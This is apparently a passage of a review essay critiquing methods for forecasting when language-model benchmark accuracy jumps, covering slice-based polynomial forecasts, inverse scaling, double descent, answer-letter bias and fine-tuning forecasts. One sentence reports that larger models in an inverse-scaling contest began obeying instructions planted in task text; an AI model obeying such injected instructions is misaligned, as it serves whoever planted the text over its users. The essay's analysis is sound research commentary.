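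The jigsaw subtask of the BLINK benchmark, in which a model picks the piece that completes an image, gives one of the clearest examples. These are the accuracies of the Qwen3-VL family on its 150 questions:

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Jigsaw accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2 billion | 64.7% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 84.0% |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 71.3% |
| 30 billion | 3 billion | 60.0% |
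| 32 billion | 32 billion | 62.0% |
| 235 billion | 22 billion | 70.7% |

From top to bottom, accuracy rises, falls and rises again, much as it does on Wu and Lo's easy slices. But two of the models are mixtures of experts, and training compute depends on active parameters. In order of active parameters, the accuracies are 64.7%, 60.0%, 84.0%, 71.3%, 70.7% and 62.0%. The peak at four billion parameters remains, but accuracy no longer rises at the end. With so few models, whether a curve has a second rise can depend on the choice of horizontal axis.

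Many of the smaller reversals could be chance. Only 133 of the 375 cases were significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. When the smaller model led by five to seven questions, about one in ten cases were significant. Reversals that repeat across model families are stronger evidence of inverse scaling. Thirteen subtasks showed it in at least three of the four families, and one of these, which requires reasoning about several views of a scene, showed it in all four.

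Most of the declines also cover only part of a model family's size range. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of all comparisons. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in each family, the smaller one led by five or more questions in 9 of 666 comparisons. A dip on a subtask usually doesn't last, but a forecaster who fits a curve to the few models just below a threshold might extrapolate from the dip.

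The prompt also matters. When both models in each pair reasoned step by step before answering, the smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero, and only 96 of the 375 cases still met the five-question cutoff. Some of that drop came from the smaller models getting worse, and some shrinkage is expected when researchers retest cases selected for large gaps. Even so, a slice's curve may partly reflect how the models were prompted.

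### Opposite movements on single questions

Changes on individual questions can also cancel out. In *Stable Curves, Unstable Items*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the number of video frames it received. When they raised the number from 128 to 256 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, 18 of 786 answers changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. These 41 changes lowered the number of correct answers by only five.

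Another of their experiments shows that this may have little to do with scale. They held the number of frames at 64 and compared evenly spaced frames with randomly chosen ones. Accuracy was almost the same, but 18 answers changed in one direction and 19 in the other, nearly as many as when the amount of video increased. Many opposing changes are therefore not enough to show that scale helps some questions and harms others. The changes also have to follow a consistent direction across a recognisable group of questions, as Wu and Lo report for their slices.

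Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, come closer to slicing by difficulty. They tested 26 vision-language models from five series, with language components of one to 72 billion parameters, and varied the size of the images as well. They then followed each question through each series, which gave 19,890 trajectories, and grouped these by average accuracy:

| Average accuracy | Share of trajectories |
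|---|---|
| Above 90% | 20.0% |
| 20% to 90% | 49.4% |
| Below 20% | 30.7% |

In the middle group, the average probability of the right option was 0.239 higher in the quarter of settings with the most compute than in the quarter with the least. The difference was only 0.014 in the lowest group. Compute here means the amount of computation needed to run the model, which grows with the model's size and the number of image tokens.

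The low group is flat partly because of how Zhao and colleagues defined it. Their averages include the largest models, so a question that those models answered reliably would usually fall in the middle group. Wu and Lo's D_q uses only models below T, so their hard slice can include questions that larger models solve. The 30.7% is therefore not an estimate of the share of a hard slice that will never improve.

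Zhao and colleagues checked whether luck had created the groups. They sorted the trajectories using half of the settings and measured accuracy on the other half. There, the low group's accuracy was still only 7% to 9%, depending on the series, and it rose by at most 1.2 percentage points each time the product of model size and image tokens doubled. The middle group gained 3.1 to 4.6 points per doubling.

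The small average gain in the low group combines much larger gains and losses on individual questions. In the 15,830 trajectories with enough data for a closer look, about 32% of the low group gained more than 0.05 in the probability of the right option, while about 28% lost more than 0.05. Only 8% to 10% of all these trajectories barely responded to compute by several measures at once. The average for a hard slice, like the average for the whole benchmark, can therefore stay flat while some questions improve and others get worse, and sorting questions by average score cannot separate the two groups.

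## Why the curves might bend

Wu and Lo suggest that the curve for easy questions may reflect deep double descent, a pattern known from networks that overfit their training data. They suggest that the curve for hard questions may come from distractor tasks, which are easier problems that a model can solve instead of the intended one. They illustrate the second explanation with an example question but test neither.

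### Deep double descent

In classical statistics, a model that is too simple misses real patterns, and one that is too complex also fits the noise in its training data. Test error should therefore fall as models grow and then rise. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that in many neural networks test error then falls a second time. In one experiment they gave 15% of the training images random wrong labels and trained image classifiers of increasing width for 4,000 passes over the data.

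To say where the peak comes, they define effective model complexity (EMC) as the largest number of training examples on which a training procedure still gets close to zero training error. If n is the number of examples in the training set, their hypothesis is:

- When EMC is well below n, more complexity lowers test error.
- When EMC is close to n, more complexity may lower or raise it.
- When EMC is well above n, more complexity lowers it again.

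Their intuition is that a model that can only just fit its training set has essentially one way to do so, and fitting the noisy examples ruins what it learned from the rest. A larger model has many ways to fit the data, and training tends to find one that fits the noise and still works on new examples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect to about three decades before the 2019 paper that made it well known, and shows it in a linear model.

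Flipped upside down, the error curve rises, falls and rises again, like the scores on Wu and Lo's easy slices. In their explanation, models just below T are overfitting, and models above T are large enough that they no longer do.

### One pass over the data

However, large language models usually read most of their training text about once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on unseen text and far from zero. The billion-parameter Pythia model saw about 300 tokens per parameter, and the 160-million-parameter one nearly 1,900. Both should have an effective model complexity far below the number of training samples, and Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesize that larger models do better in that range. They also note that double descent often disappears when training stops early enough. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are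 Equally Valuable* that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models scale, and suggest early stopping and other regularization as the reason.

Repeated text is the main exception. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, a tenth of which came from a small sample shown many times. When an 800-million-parameter model saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, its test loss was almost as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model. The damage was worst around the point where models had memorised the repeated text, as expected from double descent. Some skills could worsen much more than test loss did. With 3% repeated data, models copied a paragraph as badly as models a third of their size, although their test loss was no worse than that of a model 15% smaller.

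Web text contains many duplicates, so a similar effect could influence benchmark results. But even a threefold penalty is smaller than the sixfold size difference between the two Pythia models. On these figures, repetition would slow progress from the smaller model to the larger one but not reverse it.

Two features of Wu and Lo's results also count against double descent. Overfitting depends on the model and its training set, so a model that overfits should do worse on many benchmarks at once. Yet the same 56 models show no hump on the easy slices of ARC or HellaSwag. And in the range of compute where scores on easy MMLU questions fall, scores on hard ones rise. Double descent describes average test error and doesn't explain why the two would move in opposite directions. It is therefore a poor explanation for the easy slices, though the curves do look similar.

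### Distractor tasks

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes its 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes. The organisers tested entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, including some models that the contestants could not see. They also had people answer a sample of each winning task, and at least 98% of their answers matched the official ones. No entry won a first or second prize, largely because the entries did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in practice.

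McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes. Larger models may rely more on memorised text than on instructions, imitate mistakes common in their training data, or pick up a misleading pattern from the examples in the prompt. The fourth cause is a distractor task, as in NeQA, which negates ordinary multiple-choice questions. Asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as options, small models answer almost at random. Larger ones associate "beagle" with "dog" but fail to account for the "not", so they choose "dog" with high confidence. A still larger model might handle the negation and answer correctly, which would make the curve U-shaped.

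Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, measured the two skills separately in the GPT-3 models. Accuracy on the original questions rose roughly in a straight line with scale, while the ability to tell a negated question from the original followed an S-shaped curve. A simple formula shows how these combine. Let *a* be accuracy on the original two-option questions and *u* the share of negated questions on which the model takes account of the negation. If the two are independent,

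accuracy on negated questions = u × a + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

As long as u is below one half, knowing more facts lowers the score. With invented values:

| Model | a | u | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.10 | 26% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.95 | 91% |

Zhang and colleagues used 100 negated questions. Models clearly improved with size on the original set, so the first ingredient was present by design. With a plain prompt, three of four model families got worse with scale, but all four improved when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning.

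In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 prize tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times the compute of any model in the contest. Performance was U-shaped on six tasks, kept getting worse on four and improved throughout on one. The recovery was often partial, and on NeQA the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks cause the U shape, but they call this explanation speculative and did not test it. They add that measuring performance on the distractor task alone would not settle the question, because being good at the distractor can help or hurt performance on the true task.

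### Do the hard MMLU questions contain distractors?

Wu and Lo's example from the hardest tenth of MMLU asks in which direction, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow". These are the average probabilities from models below T:

| Option | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A. Hot to cold ever | 0.24 |
| B. Cold to hot ever | 0.29 |
| C. Hot to cold without external energy | 0.29 |
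| D. Cold to hot without external energy (right) | 0.18 |

They argue that small models overlook the negation and choose C, which would be right without it. But option B gets just as much probability, and it is wrong with or without the negation. The two hot-to-cold options together get 0.53 and the two cold-to-hot options 0.47, so the models only slightly favour the direction in which heat flows. An average over all the small models also cannot show whether the error grew with scale.

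Other examples from the same slice are mixed. One question is how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80%. The obvious wrong answer is 28, the number the student must get right. But the 160-million-parameter Pythia, the lowest-scoring of the three Pythia models on this question, gave 28 a probability of only 0.07 and put 0.55 on 8. The billion-parameter model gave 28 a probability of 0.34, although its overall score had begun to recover. A biology question about which trait is an exception to a rule fits the theory better, because the 160-million-parameter model put 0.49 on a trait that follows the rule.

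The timing also fits the distractor explanation poorly. In many of the contest's model families, accuracy on NeQA stayed near chance until about 10²² FLOPs (M = 1) and only then fell below it. PaLM's recoveries came at scales up to M = 3.4. Accuracy on the hard MMLU slices falls among the smallest models and starts to recover before M = 1.5, and in the Pythia examples it is lowest at M = −0.5. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models answer NeQA at random because they cannot handle the format. For distractors to explain the fall on MMLU, models that small would have to handle a four-option format well enough to be misled by its content. Some questions may have simpler distractors than NeQA, but the early fall is a reason to look for explanations that require less understanding from the models.

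### Lucky guesses and shared mistakes

Selection is one such explanation. Sorting questions by the small models' scores puts some in the easy slice because those models guessed well by chance, and others in the hard slice because they guessed badly. The larger models would not have the same bad luck, so their scores on the hard questions would rise somewhat even if they had learned nothing. Selection cannot explain the rise on easy questions above T.

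Independent guessing also cannot explain why the small models do so badly on the hardest questions. When Wu and Lo ranked questions by accuracy instead of the TC Brier score, accuracy on the hardest tenth dropped to almost zero and stayed there. If 30 models had guessed independently, each with a 25% chance of being right, accuracy on the worst tenth of the questions would still average about 12%. So the small models must share many of their mistakes. Wu and Lo attribute the low accuracy to distracting questions, but any habit the models share would have the same effect.

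### A favourite letter

On MMLU, that habit could be a preference for one answer letter. For example, the smallest models might give every option 0.25, slightly larger ones might always give C 0.40 and the other letters 0.20, and even larger ones might give every option 0.25 again. None of these probabilities reflects knowledge of the subjects. The TC Brier score would go from −0.56 to −0.36 and back when C is right, and from −0.56 to −0.64 and back when another letter is right. The ranking would put the C questions at the easy end, producing a hump there and a dip everywhere else. If each letter is right equally often, the benchmark average would move by less than 0.01.

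Such a bias may have affected the contest's Modus Tollens task, in which a model must say whether a logical conclusion is valid and the right answer is always "Yes". Accuracy was usually close to 100% or close to 0%, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model biased towards one answer would give it to every question. The fall from 100% to 0% could therefore reflect a change in which answer the models prefer as much as a decline in their logical ability. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem on NeQA by balancing the right answers between A and B, so that always choosing the same letter would give 50% accuracy.

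For the MMLU slices, the evidence is only suggestive. Wu and Lo print the Pythia models' probabilities for six of the easiest questions and six of the hardest. The right answer is C four times and D twice on the easy ones, while on the hard ones it is D four times and never C. The 160-million-parameter model gave C the highest probability on half of the twelve questions. Twelve questions chosen to illustrate the two shapes cannot establish a bias. Counting the right letters in each full slice would be quick and much more informative.

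A preference for certain letters also could not explain the curves' shapes on tasks where a model scores the text of each answer without letter labels, but a preference for short or common answers might.

### Changes in confidence

Third, models may become more confident and then less so. In the example below, a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, and only its confidence, c, changes. The probability of the right option is 0.25 + c on the questions it gets right and 0.25 − c on those it gets wrong.

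| Model | c | Questions it gets right | Questions it gets wrong | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.57 |
| Medium | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| Larger | 0.05 | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.57 |

Accuracy is 50% throughout, yet one group shows a hump and the other a dip, while the mean barely moves.

The Pythia examples look much like this. Across the twelve questions, the average probability of the model's favourite option rises from 0.44 to 0.57 and then falls to 0.33 as the models grow. Between the second model and the third, the probability of the right option moves closer to 0.25 on all twelve questions, both easy and hard. This inference rests on examples that Wu and Lo picked because the middle model was unusually right or wrong on them, so a random sample would probably show a smaller swing.

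Some of the early movement may be rounding error. Wu and Lo ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 only to the nearest whole number. A language model gives each option a raw score and exponentiates it to get a probability, so if the raw scores are rounded to whole numbers, the ratio between any two probabilities must be a power of e (1, 2.7, 7.4 and so on). The smallest Pythia's printed probabilities fit this pattern on all twelve questions. On four unrelated questions, it gave one option 0.48 and the other three 0.17. A slight preference in such a model can appear only as a tie or as odds of almost three to one. The 160-million-parameter model's probabilities fit raw scores rounded to the nearest half. Running both models in 32-bit arithmetic would show how much of the difference between them is due to rounding.

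Confidence alone cannot explain the whole pattern. Wu and Lo still found a clear hump on the easiest questions when they used accuracy, which ignores confidence, both to rank the questions and to draw the curves. Confidence better explains the results on the hard questions, where accuracy stayed near zero while the TC Brier score fell and recovered. It may also have affected another contest task, Prompt Injection, the only winner that McKenzie and colleagues scored by loss instead of accuracy. Scores on that task improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs and then worsened. McKenzie and colleagues mainly attribute this to larger models beginning to obey instructions planted in the text, but they note that growing confidence in wrong answers could also worsen a score based on loss.

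### When larger models write too much

Selection also matters in more recent work on inverse scaling. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks. On 115 of the questions (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion, by 28.4 percentage points on average. Hakim argues that the larger models do worse because they write long answers and introduce errors as they elaborate.

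To test this, Hakim gave the 115 questions to three small and four large models, using three prompts. One set no length limit, one asked for a brief answer, and one asked for only the answer.

| Prompt | Small models' lead over large models |
|---|---|
| No limit | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 7.8 points |

With the brief prompt, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by about three points. The large models overtook the small ones on only two benchmarks, GSM8K and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, which together contain 24 of the 115 questions. On BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, the small models' lead grew slightly.

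The prompt clearly made a difference, but how much is uncertain. Hakim calls the two-thirds reduction an upper bound, because the large models in this experiment were partly chosen for their tendency to overelaborate. The questions were also selected because large models had failed them under the original prompt, so almost any change of prompt might have narrowed the gap. A reworded prompt with no request for brevity would have been a useful comparison. The scoring may also have contributed. On multiple-choice questions, only the brief prompt included an instruction to answer with a letter, and the grading program marked an answer wrong if it could not find a clear choice. Hakim checked the program by hand on 200 random responses and found it 98.5% accurate, but it could have been less accurate on long answers to these particular questions.

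Long answers cannot have bent Wu and Lo's curves, because their models wrote no answers and were scored directly from the option probabilities. Hakim's study is still relevant because it shows that inverse scaling on ordinary benchmark questions can depend on the prompt. The best change to the prompt varies, since brevity helped on Hakim's questions but longer reasoning turned inverse scaling into improvement on NeQA.

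### Checks that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions, and most of the checks need only models and questions that already exist:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Double descent | The hump moves to larger models with more training data, and grows with repetition | Train one family on different amounts of new and repeated text |
| Distractor tasks | Probability collects on a particular wrong answer, wherever it is listed | Shuffle the options, or remove the negation |
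| Lucky guesses | The slices move closer together when other models do the ranking | Rank with some model families and plot the others |
| Favourite letters | The slices move closer together when the letters change | Show each question with the right answer in every position, and average |
| Confidence | The score bends while accuracy within the slice stays level | Rescale the probabilities so that all models are equally confident |

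Ranking the questions with separate models would remove the effect of luck but not of biases the models share. If every small model favours option C, a ranking made with one family will still separate the questions whose correct answer is C from the rest when the other families are tested. Shuffling the options corrects for this, so the two checks work best together. If the hump and dip remained after both, that would be much stronger evidence that the content of the questions causes them.

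The forecast depends on why the hard slice recovers. If models are learning to reject distractors, its score can keep rising towards 0. If they are only becoming less overconfident or no longer favouring one answer letter, the score should level off near −0.56, the score for an even guess, until they learn something about the subject. The two curves could look the same below T, so a forecaster who extends the upward trend is assuming that models are learning to reject distractors.

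## From two fitted curves to a forecast threshold

Wu and Lo turn the two opposing shapes into a forecast by extending each one separately and averaging the results. The benchmark's own score lies somewhere between the easy slice and the hard slice, so a forecast for both gives an estimate of the score sandwiched between them. Slice-and-Sandwich has seven steps:

1. Choose the threshold T and keep only the models with M below it.
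2. Rank the questions by those models' average TC Brier score and cut the list into three equal slices.
3. Calculate each model's average score on the easy slice and on the hard slice.
4. Fit a polynomial of degree 5 in M to the easy averages and one of degree 2 to the hard averages.
5. Extend both curves past T and take their mean at each value of M.
6. Convert that mean into accuracy, using a straight line fitted to the small models' scores and accuracies.
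7. Add a constant, which shifts the whole curve up or down.

Written as a formula, the forecast accuracy is

A(M) = a + b × [E(M) + H(M)] / 2 + s

where E and H are the two polynomials, a and b come from the straight line, and s is the shift. The medium slice drops out after step 2, so the forecast rests on two thirds of the questions.

### A worked example

Suppose the largest model in the fit is at M = 1.5 and the two polynomials continue as in the table below. The numbers are invented. The conversion uses the line through two points on a four-option test, an even guess (−0.5625, 25% right) and a perfect result (0, 100% right), with the shift set to zero.

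| Log compute M | Easy slice | Hard slice | Mean | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.46 | −0.66 | −0.56 | 25% |
| 2.0 | −0.39 | −0.63 | −0.51 | 32% |
| 2.5 | −0.20 | −0.58 | −0.39 | 48% |
| 3.0 | +0.10 | −0.51 | −0.21 | 73% |

At M = 2.5, the slices are at −0.20 and −0.58. Their mean is −0.39, which the line turns into 48%.

The forecaster still needs a rule for reading a threshold off this curve. One possible rule puts the onset at the lowest M where predicted accuracy reaches 30% and then stays above it. This gives M ≈ 1.9, or about 7.9 × 10²² FLOPs. Using 35% instead moves the onset to M ≈ 2.1, which is about 60% more compute. Someone judging by eye might pick 1.5, where the curve begins to bend. All three thresholds come from the same forecast, so a forecaster who chooses the rule after seeing the larger models' results can make the forecast look considerably more accurate.

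The conversion to accuracy is a second extrapolation, because in practice the line is fitted to small models, whose accuracies are all close to chance, and a forecast of 48% lies far outside that range. The slope is also likely to be too shallow, because below T some of the variation in the TC Brier score comes from changes in confidence that don't affect accuracy. If this halved the slope in the example, the forecast at M = 2.5 would fall from 48% to about 37%, and the onset under the 30% rule would move from 1.9 to 2.1.

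A constant shift can correct the forecast's level but not its slope or the position of its bend. Some correction is reasonable because the mean of the easy and hard slices equals the benchmark's score only when the medium slice lies halfway between them. If the medium slice in the third row of the table were −0.42, the mean of all three slices would be −0.40 and the accuracy 47%. The error from leaving out the medium slice is small here, but it may change as models grow. The shift also has to be estimated from the small models alone for the result to count as a forecast.

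### What the polynomials assume

A polynomial of degree n can change direction at most n − 1 times. A quadratic changes direction exactly once, which fits the U shape of the hard slices. The curve for the easy slices has to change direction twice, so it needs a polynomial of at least degree three.

The behaviour at the two ends matters as well. If the coefficient on the highest power is positive, a curve of odd degree starts low and finishes high, and a curve of even degree is high at both ends. An odd degree therefore suits the easy slice and an even one the hard slice. (A passage in Wu and Lo's appendix has the two words the wrong way round, evidently by a slip.)

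The fit to the hard slice is more secure than the fit to the easy slice. The models in the fit already show the turn on the hard slice, but their scores on the easy slice are still falling when the data end. The polynomial therefore extrapolates the easy slice's turn only from signs that the fall is slowing, and those signs come mostly from the few largest models.

A calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose 36 models are evenly spaced from M = −1 to M = 1.5, and each one's slice score departs from the true trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03. The usual regression formulas then give these standard errors at M = 2, half a unit past the end of the data:

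| Polynomial | Standard error of the slice score at M = 2 | Effect on forecast accuracy after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | 0.03 | 2 points |
| Degree 3 | 0.06 | 4 points |
| Degree 5 | 0.33 | 22 points |

The last figure is larger than the 18-point gap on MMLU between the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the largest GPT-3. It is also optimistic, because it holds only if the true trend is a polynomial of degree 5 and the models' errors are independent. Models from one family tend to err together. A cubic can already make the two turns that the easy slice needs and would give a much steadier forecast. The extra flexibility of degree 5 would help if the real curve bends more sharply than a cubic can, but it makes predictions outside the range of the data much less reliable.

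Fitted polynomials can also exceed the maximum TC Brier score, which is 0. In the worked example, the easy slice's curve reaches +0.10 at M = 3, and capping it at 0 would lower the forecast there from 73% to 66%. If extended, the hard slice's quadratic would also pass 0, at about M = 5.1, and would still be accelerating at that point. Real scores must rise more slowly as they approach 0. Slice-and-Sandwich is therefore better suited to estimating when a rise begins than how high accuracy eventually goes.

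### Results against the sigmoid

For comparison, Wu and Lo fit a sigmoid directly to benchmark accuracy, without slicing. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, trace this approach to earlier forecasts by Lukas Finnveden and David Owen and write it as

log(E / (1 − E)) ≈ α + β × log C

where E is the model's error rate, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and C is training compute. The left-hand side stretches the S-shaped curve into a straight line, so fitting it means finding one slope and one intercept. Owen fitted it to public models from several families at once, as Wu and Lo do.

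For MMLU, arithmetic and Persian-QA, Wu and Lo plot both forecasts alongside the held-out models' accuracies and conclude that Slice-and-Sandwich anticipates the rise, and does so much better than the sigmoid. Analogical similarity, where the sigmoid forecast stays flat, is a harder test of the reasoning behind Slice-and-Sandwich. The easy slice there has no upturn at T, so a degree-5 curve that turned up at the right moment would give a good forecast for the wrong reason.

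The paper presents its results as plots and gives no number for the forecast error on any task. A reader can see that one curve passes closer to the held-out models than another, but not how many percentage points it misses by or how far the forecast onset is from T.

The sigmoid is also a weak baseline here. The data it is fitted to are flat by construction, so it usually forecasts a flat line, and almost any method that predicts some increase past T will beat it. A stricter comparison would include a crude rule, such as one that assumes accuracy starts rising immediately after the largest model in the fit and then climbs at a rate typical of other benchmarks.

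Slicing explains only part of the sigmoid's poor performance. Ruan and colleagues fitted performance as a sigmoid function of compute on four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier work had labelled emergent, including Persian-QA. The curves extrapolated badly and were a poor match even for the models used to fit them. Ruan and colleagues attributed this to model families gaining different amounts of ability from the same compute. Wu and Lo take their compute figures from this work and also pool families, so the problem affects their polynomials too.

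More flexible methods do not necessarily do better. Ye, Fu and colleagues mainly used neural networks and decision trees instead of sigmoids in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), which Wu and Lo cite in connection with the baseline. They collected 56,143 results from BIG-Bench, covering 51 models and 313 tasks, and trained predictors to estimate a score from the model family, its size, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. When they hid a random tenth of the results, the best predictors explained more than 95% of the variation in the hidden scores, and still explained 94% on emergent tasks.

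Hiding results at random is an easy test, because the predictor can see the same jump in a neighbouring model or with a different number of examples. Ye and colleagues also tried hiding the largest model in a family:

| Hidden results | Share of variation explained | Typical error (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with three examples | 93% | 0.06 |
| Largest GPT-3 | 70% | 0.13 |
| Largest PaLM | 15% | 0.27 |

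The predictors were trained on thousands of results from other models, including models that had already passed the threshold on many of the tasks, but they still predicted the largest PaLM's results poorly. Extrapolating to a larger model is therefore much harder than filling gaps in the results of existing ones, and Slice-and-Sandwich extrapolates from a single benchmark, using only the models below the threshold.

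### Other settings and Hard-Lift

Wu and Lo vary the degrees of the polynomials, the number of slices and the point at which the training data end. The first two matter because forecasters working with a new benchmark have to choose them without guidance from the benchmark itself. More slices would separate the opposing shapes more cleanly, but if the forecaster still extrapolated only the easiest and hardest slices, most of the questions would go unused. With ten slices, those two would contain only a fifth of the questions.

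Changing the cut-off is the most informative of the three tests. When Wu and Lo lower the MMLU cut-off from M = 1.5 to M = 1.3 and keep the degree-5 polynomial, the forecast fails. This is a small change in compute, from about 3.2 × 10²² FLOPs to 2.0 × 10²², a factor of 1.6. If a developer scales up by a factor of ten between generations, its largest model would usually be below the threshold by much more than a factor of 1.6.

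The calculation with 36 evenly spaced models suggests why an earlier cut-off makes the forecast so much worse. Ending that series at M = 1.3 removes only three models, but it more than doubles the standard error of the degree-5 curve at M = 2. Those three models are the ones that show whether the fall in the easy slice is slowing, and without them the curve has to extend further beyond the data. A lower degree would reduce this sensitivity, but a forecaster would need to choose it before knowing which degree gave the right answer.

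Wu and Lo also describe a simpler variant called Hard-Lift, which extrapolates only the hard slice and then lifts the resulting curve to the level of the whole benchmark. This avoids the least reliable part of the procedure, using a degree-5 polynomial to predict a turn that the data don't yet show. The hard slice is fitted with a quadratic, which has only three coefficients, and the bottom of its U already appears in the results of models below T.

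However, Hard-Lift assumes that the whole benchmark will improve at the rate of its hardest third. Wu and Lo attribute the sharp rise in accuracy to scores on easy questions beginning to rise again, which Hard-Lift leaves out. In the worked example, the hard slice gains 0.08 between M = 1.5 and M = 2.5. Lifting it to the benchmark's level gives a score of −0.48 and an accuracy of 36%, compared with 48% when both slices contribute. Hard-Lift can also predict a rise too early, because the hard slice is already rising below T while the benchmark is flat. In Wu and Lo's tests, it does not always beat even the sigmoid. Leaving out the easy slice should matter least on tasks like analogical similarity, where that slice has no upturn at the threshold.

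### Does the method predict the threshold?

Wu and Lo present Slice-and-Sandwich as a way to predict both the emergence threshold and performance beyond it. The evidence is stronger for the performance predictions. Wu and Lo fitted the curves without the held-out models, and the forecast still rises roughly as those models' accuracy does, which a flat line would miss.

Wu and Lo supplied the threshold themselves by ending the training data at a T chosen by eye. A method that always forecast a rise straight after the last data point would locate the threshold correctly in every one of these tests without using the slices. To show that the slices contain information about T, the forecast onset would have to stay in roughly the same place when the data ended at different distances below T. The test at M = 1.3 checks this, and the method did not pass it on MMLU.

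Even slight access to the answer can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Ye and colleagues measured this by using a tenth of the hidden results solely to choose their predictors' settings, such as the number of layers and when to stop training. The share of variation explained rose from 70% to 82% for the largest GPT-3, and from 15% to 57% for the largest PaLM. Choosing T by eye is a different kind of access, and its effect could be smaller or larger.

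The shapes of the curves also leave the method with no natural way to forecast that accuracy will stay at chance. A quadratic that opens upwards eventually rises, whatever the task, and so does a degree-5 polynomial with a positive leading coefficient. Their average rises too, because the fifth-power term outgrows the others at large M. If that term's coefficient is negative, the forecast eventually falls below any possible score. When the fitted curves have the expected shapes, the data determine only when the rise comes.

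That would be harmless if every flat benchmark were about to improve sharply, but some stay flat across all the models anyone has trained. Selection and changes in confidence can both produce a dip in the hard slice without any learning, and a quadratic fitted to such a dip would forecast an improvement that never happens. Wu and Lo did not test for such false alarms. They sliced three benchmarks without a sharp jump but made no forecasts for them. Those three would not have been ideal anyway, because performance on them improves steadily from early on. A better test would use tasks that remained at chance up to the largest available model, with the training data cut off well before that point.

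Other methods do produce false alarms. When Ye and colleagues hid all of a model family's results on a task, a common mistake of their predictors was to overestimate performance, and in several cases the predictor forecast an emergent ability that the models did not have. They picked their worst examples by a measure that penalises errors most on tasks where scores barely vary, so these cases don't show how common false alarms are.

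### How far ahead a forecast can reach

One method tested on the same benchmark reports a lead, meaning how much less compute the largest model in the fit used than a model at the threshold. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, define the task as locating the threshold using only models that still perform near chance. They describe accuracy as a flat line joined to a sloping one:

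accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's training loss, B is the floor and A is the slope. The threshold is at the elbow, where L equals E. Two people who apply this rule to the same data should get the same threshold.

Their forecast relies on the finding that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task moves the elbow towards weaker models, and that more examples move it further. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned partly trained versions of the OpenLLaMA models on different numbers of examples, D, and described the movement of the elbow as

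E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They then extended this curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning. They estimated a probability distribution for the elbow as well as a single best value. On MMLU and GSM8K, the distribution peaked near the true threshold and had a fairly long tail.

Snell and colleagues' method could locate the threshold on MMLU from models with up to 4.3 times less compute, a lead of about 0.6 in log compute. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it could do so with 1.9 times less compute, a lead of about 0.3. Slice-and-Sandwich failed on MMLU with a lead of 0.2. The comparison is rough because Snell and colleagues worked with a single model family and measured scale by training loss, both of which make the trend cleaner. Their method also uses much more information, since it needs access to the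 models' weights, a set of training examples and many fine-tuning runs, while Slice-and-Sandwich needs only the probabilities that existing models give to the answers.

Snell and colleagues likewise chose four benchmarks on which larger models were already known to succeed, so their results provide little evidence about false alarms. A 4.3-fold lead is still smaller than the tenfold step that may separate one generation of models from the next.

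### Making the forecast in advance

A convincing test of Slice-and-Sandwich would start with a benchmark on which every available model still scores near chance. Before any larger model appeared, the forecaster would publish the ranking of the questions, the number of slices, the degrees of the polynomials, the conversion line, the shift and the rule for reading off the onset. Each of these can change the forecast. In the worked example, changing the onset rule alone moved the forecast by 60% in compute.

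The forecast would also need a range. One way to get it is to leave out one model family at a time, repeat the entire procedure and see how far the onset moves. Leaving out single models would make the range too narrow, because the rest of the family would share the omitted model's peculiarities. If some of the repeated forecasts turned downwards instead of upwards, the data would not yet determine when a rise will come.

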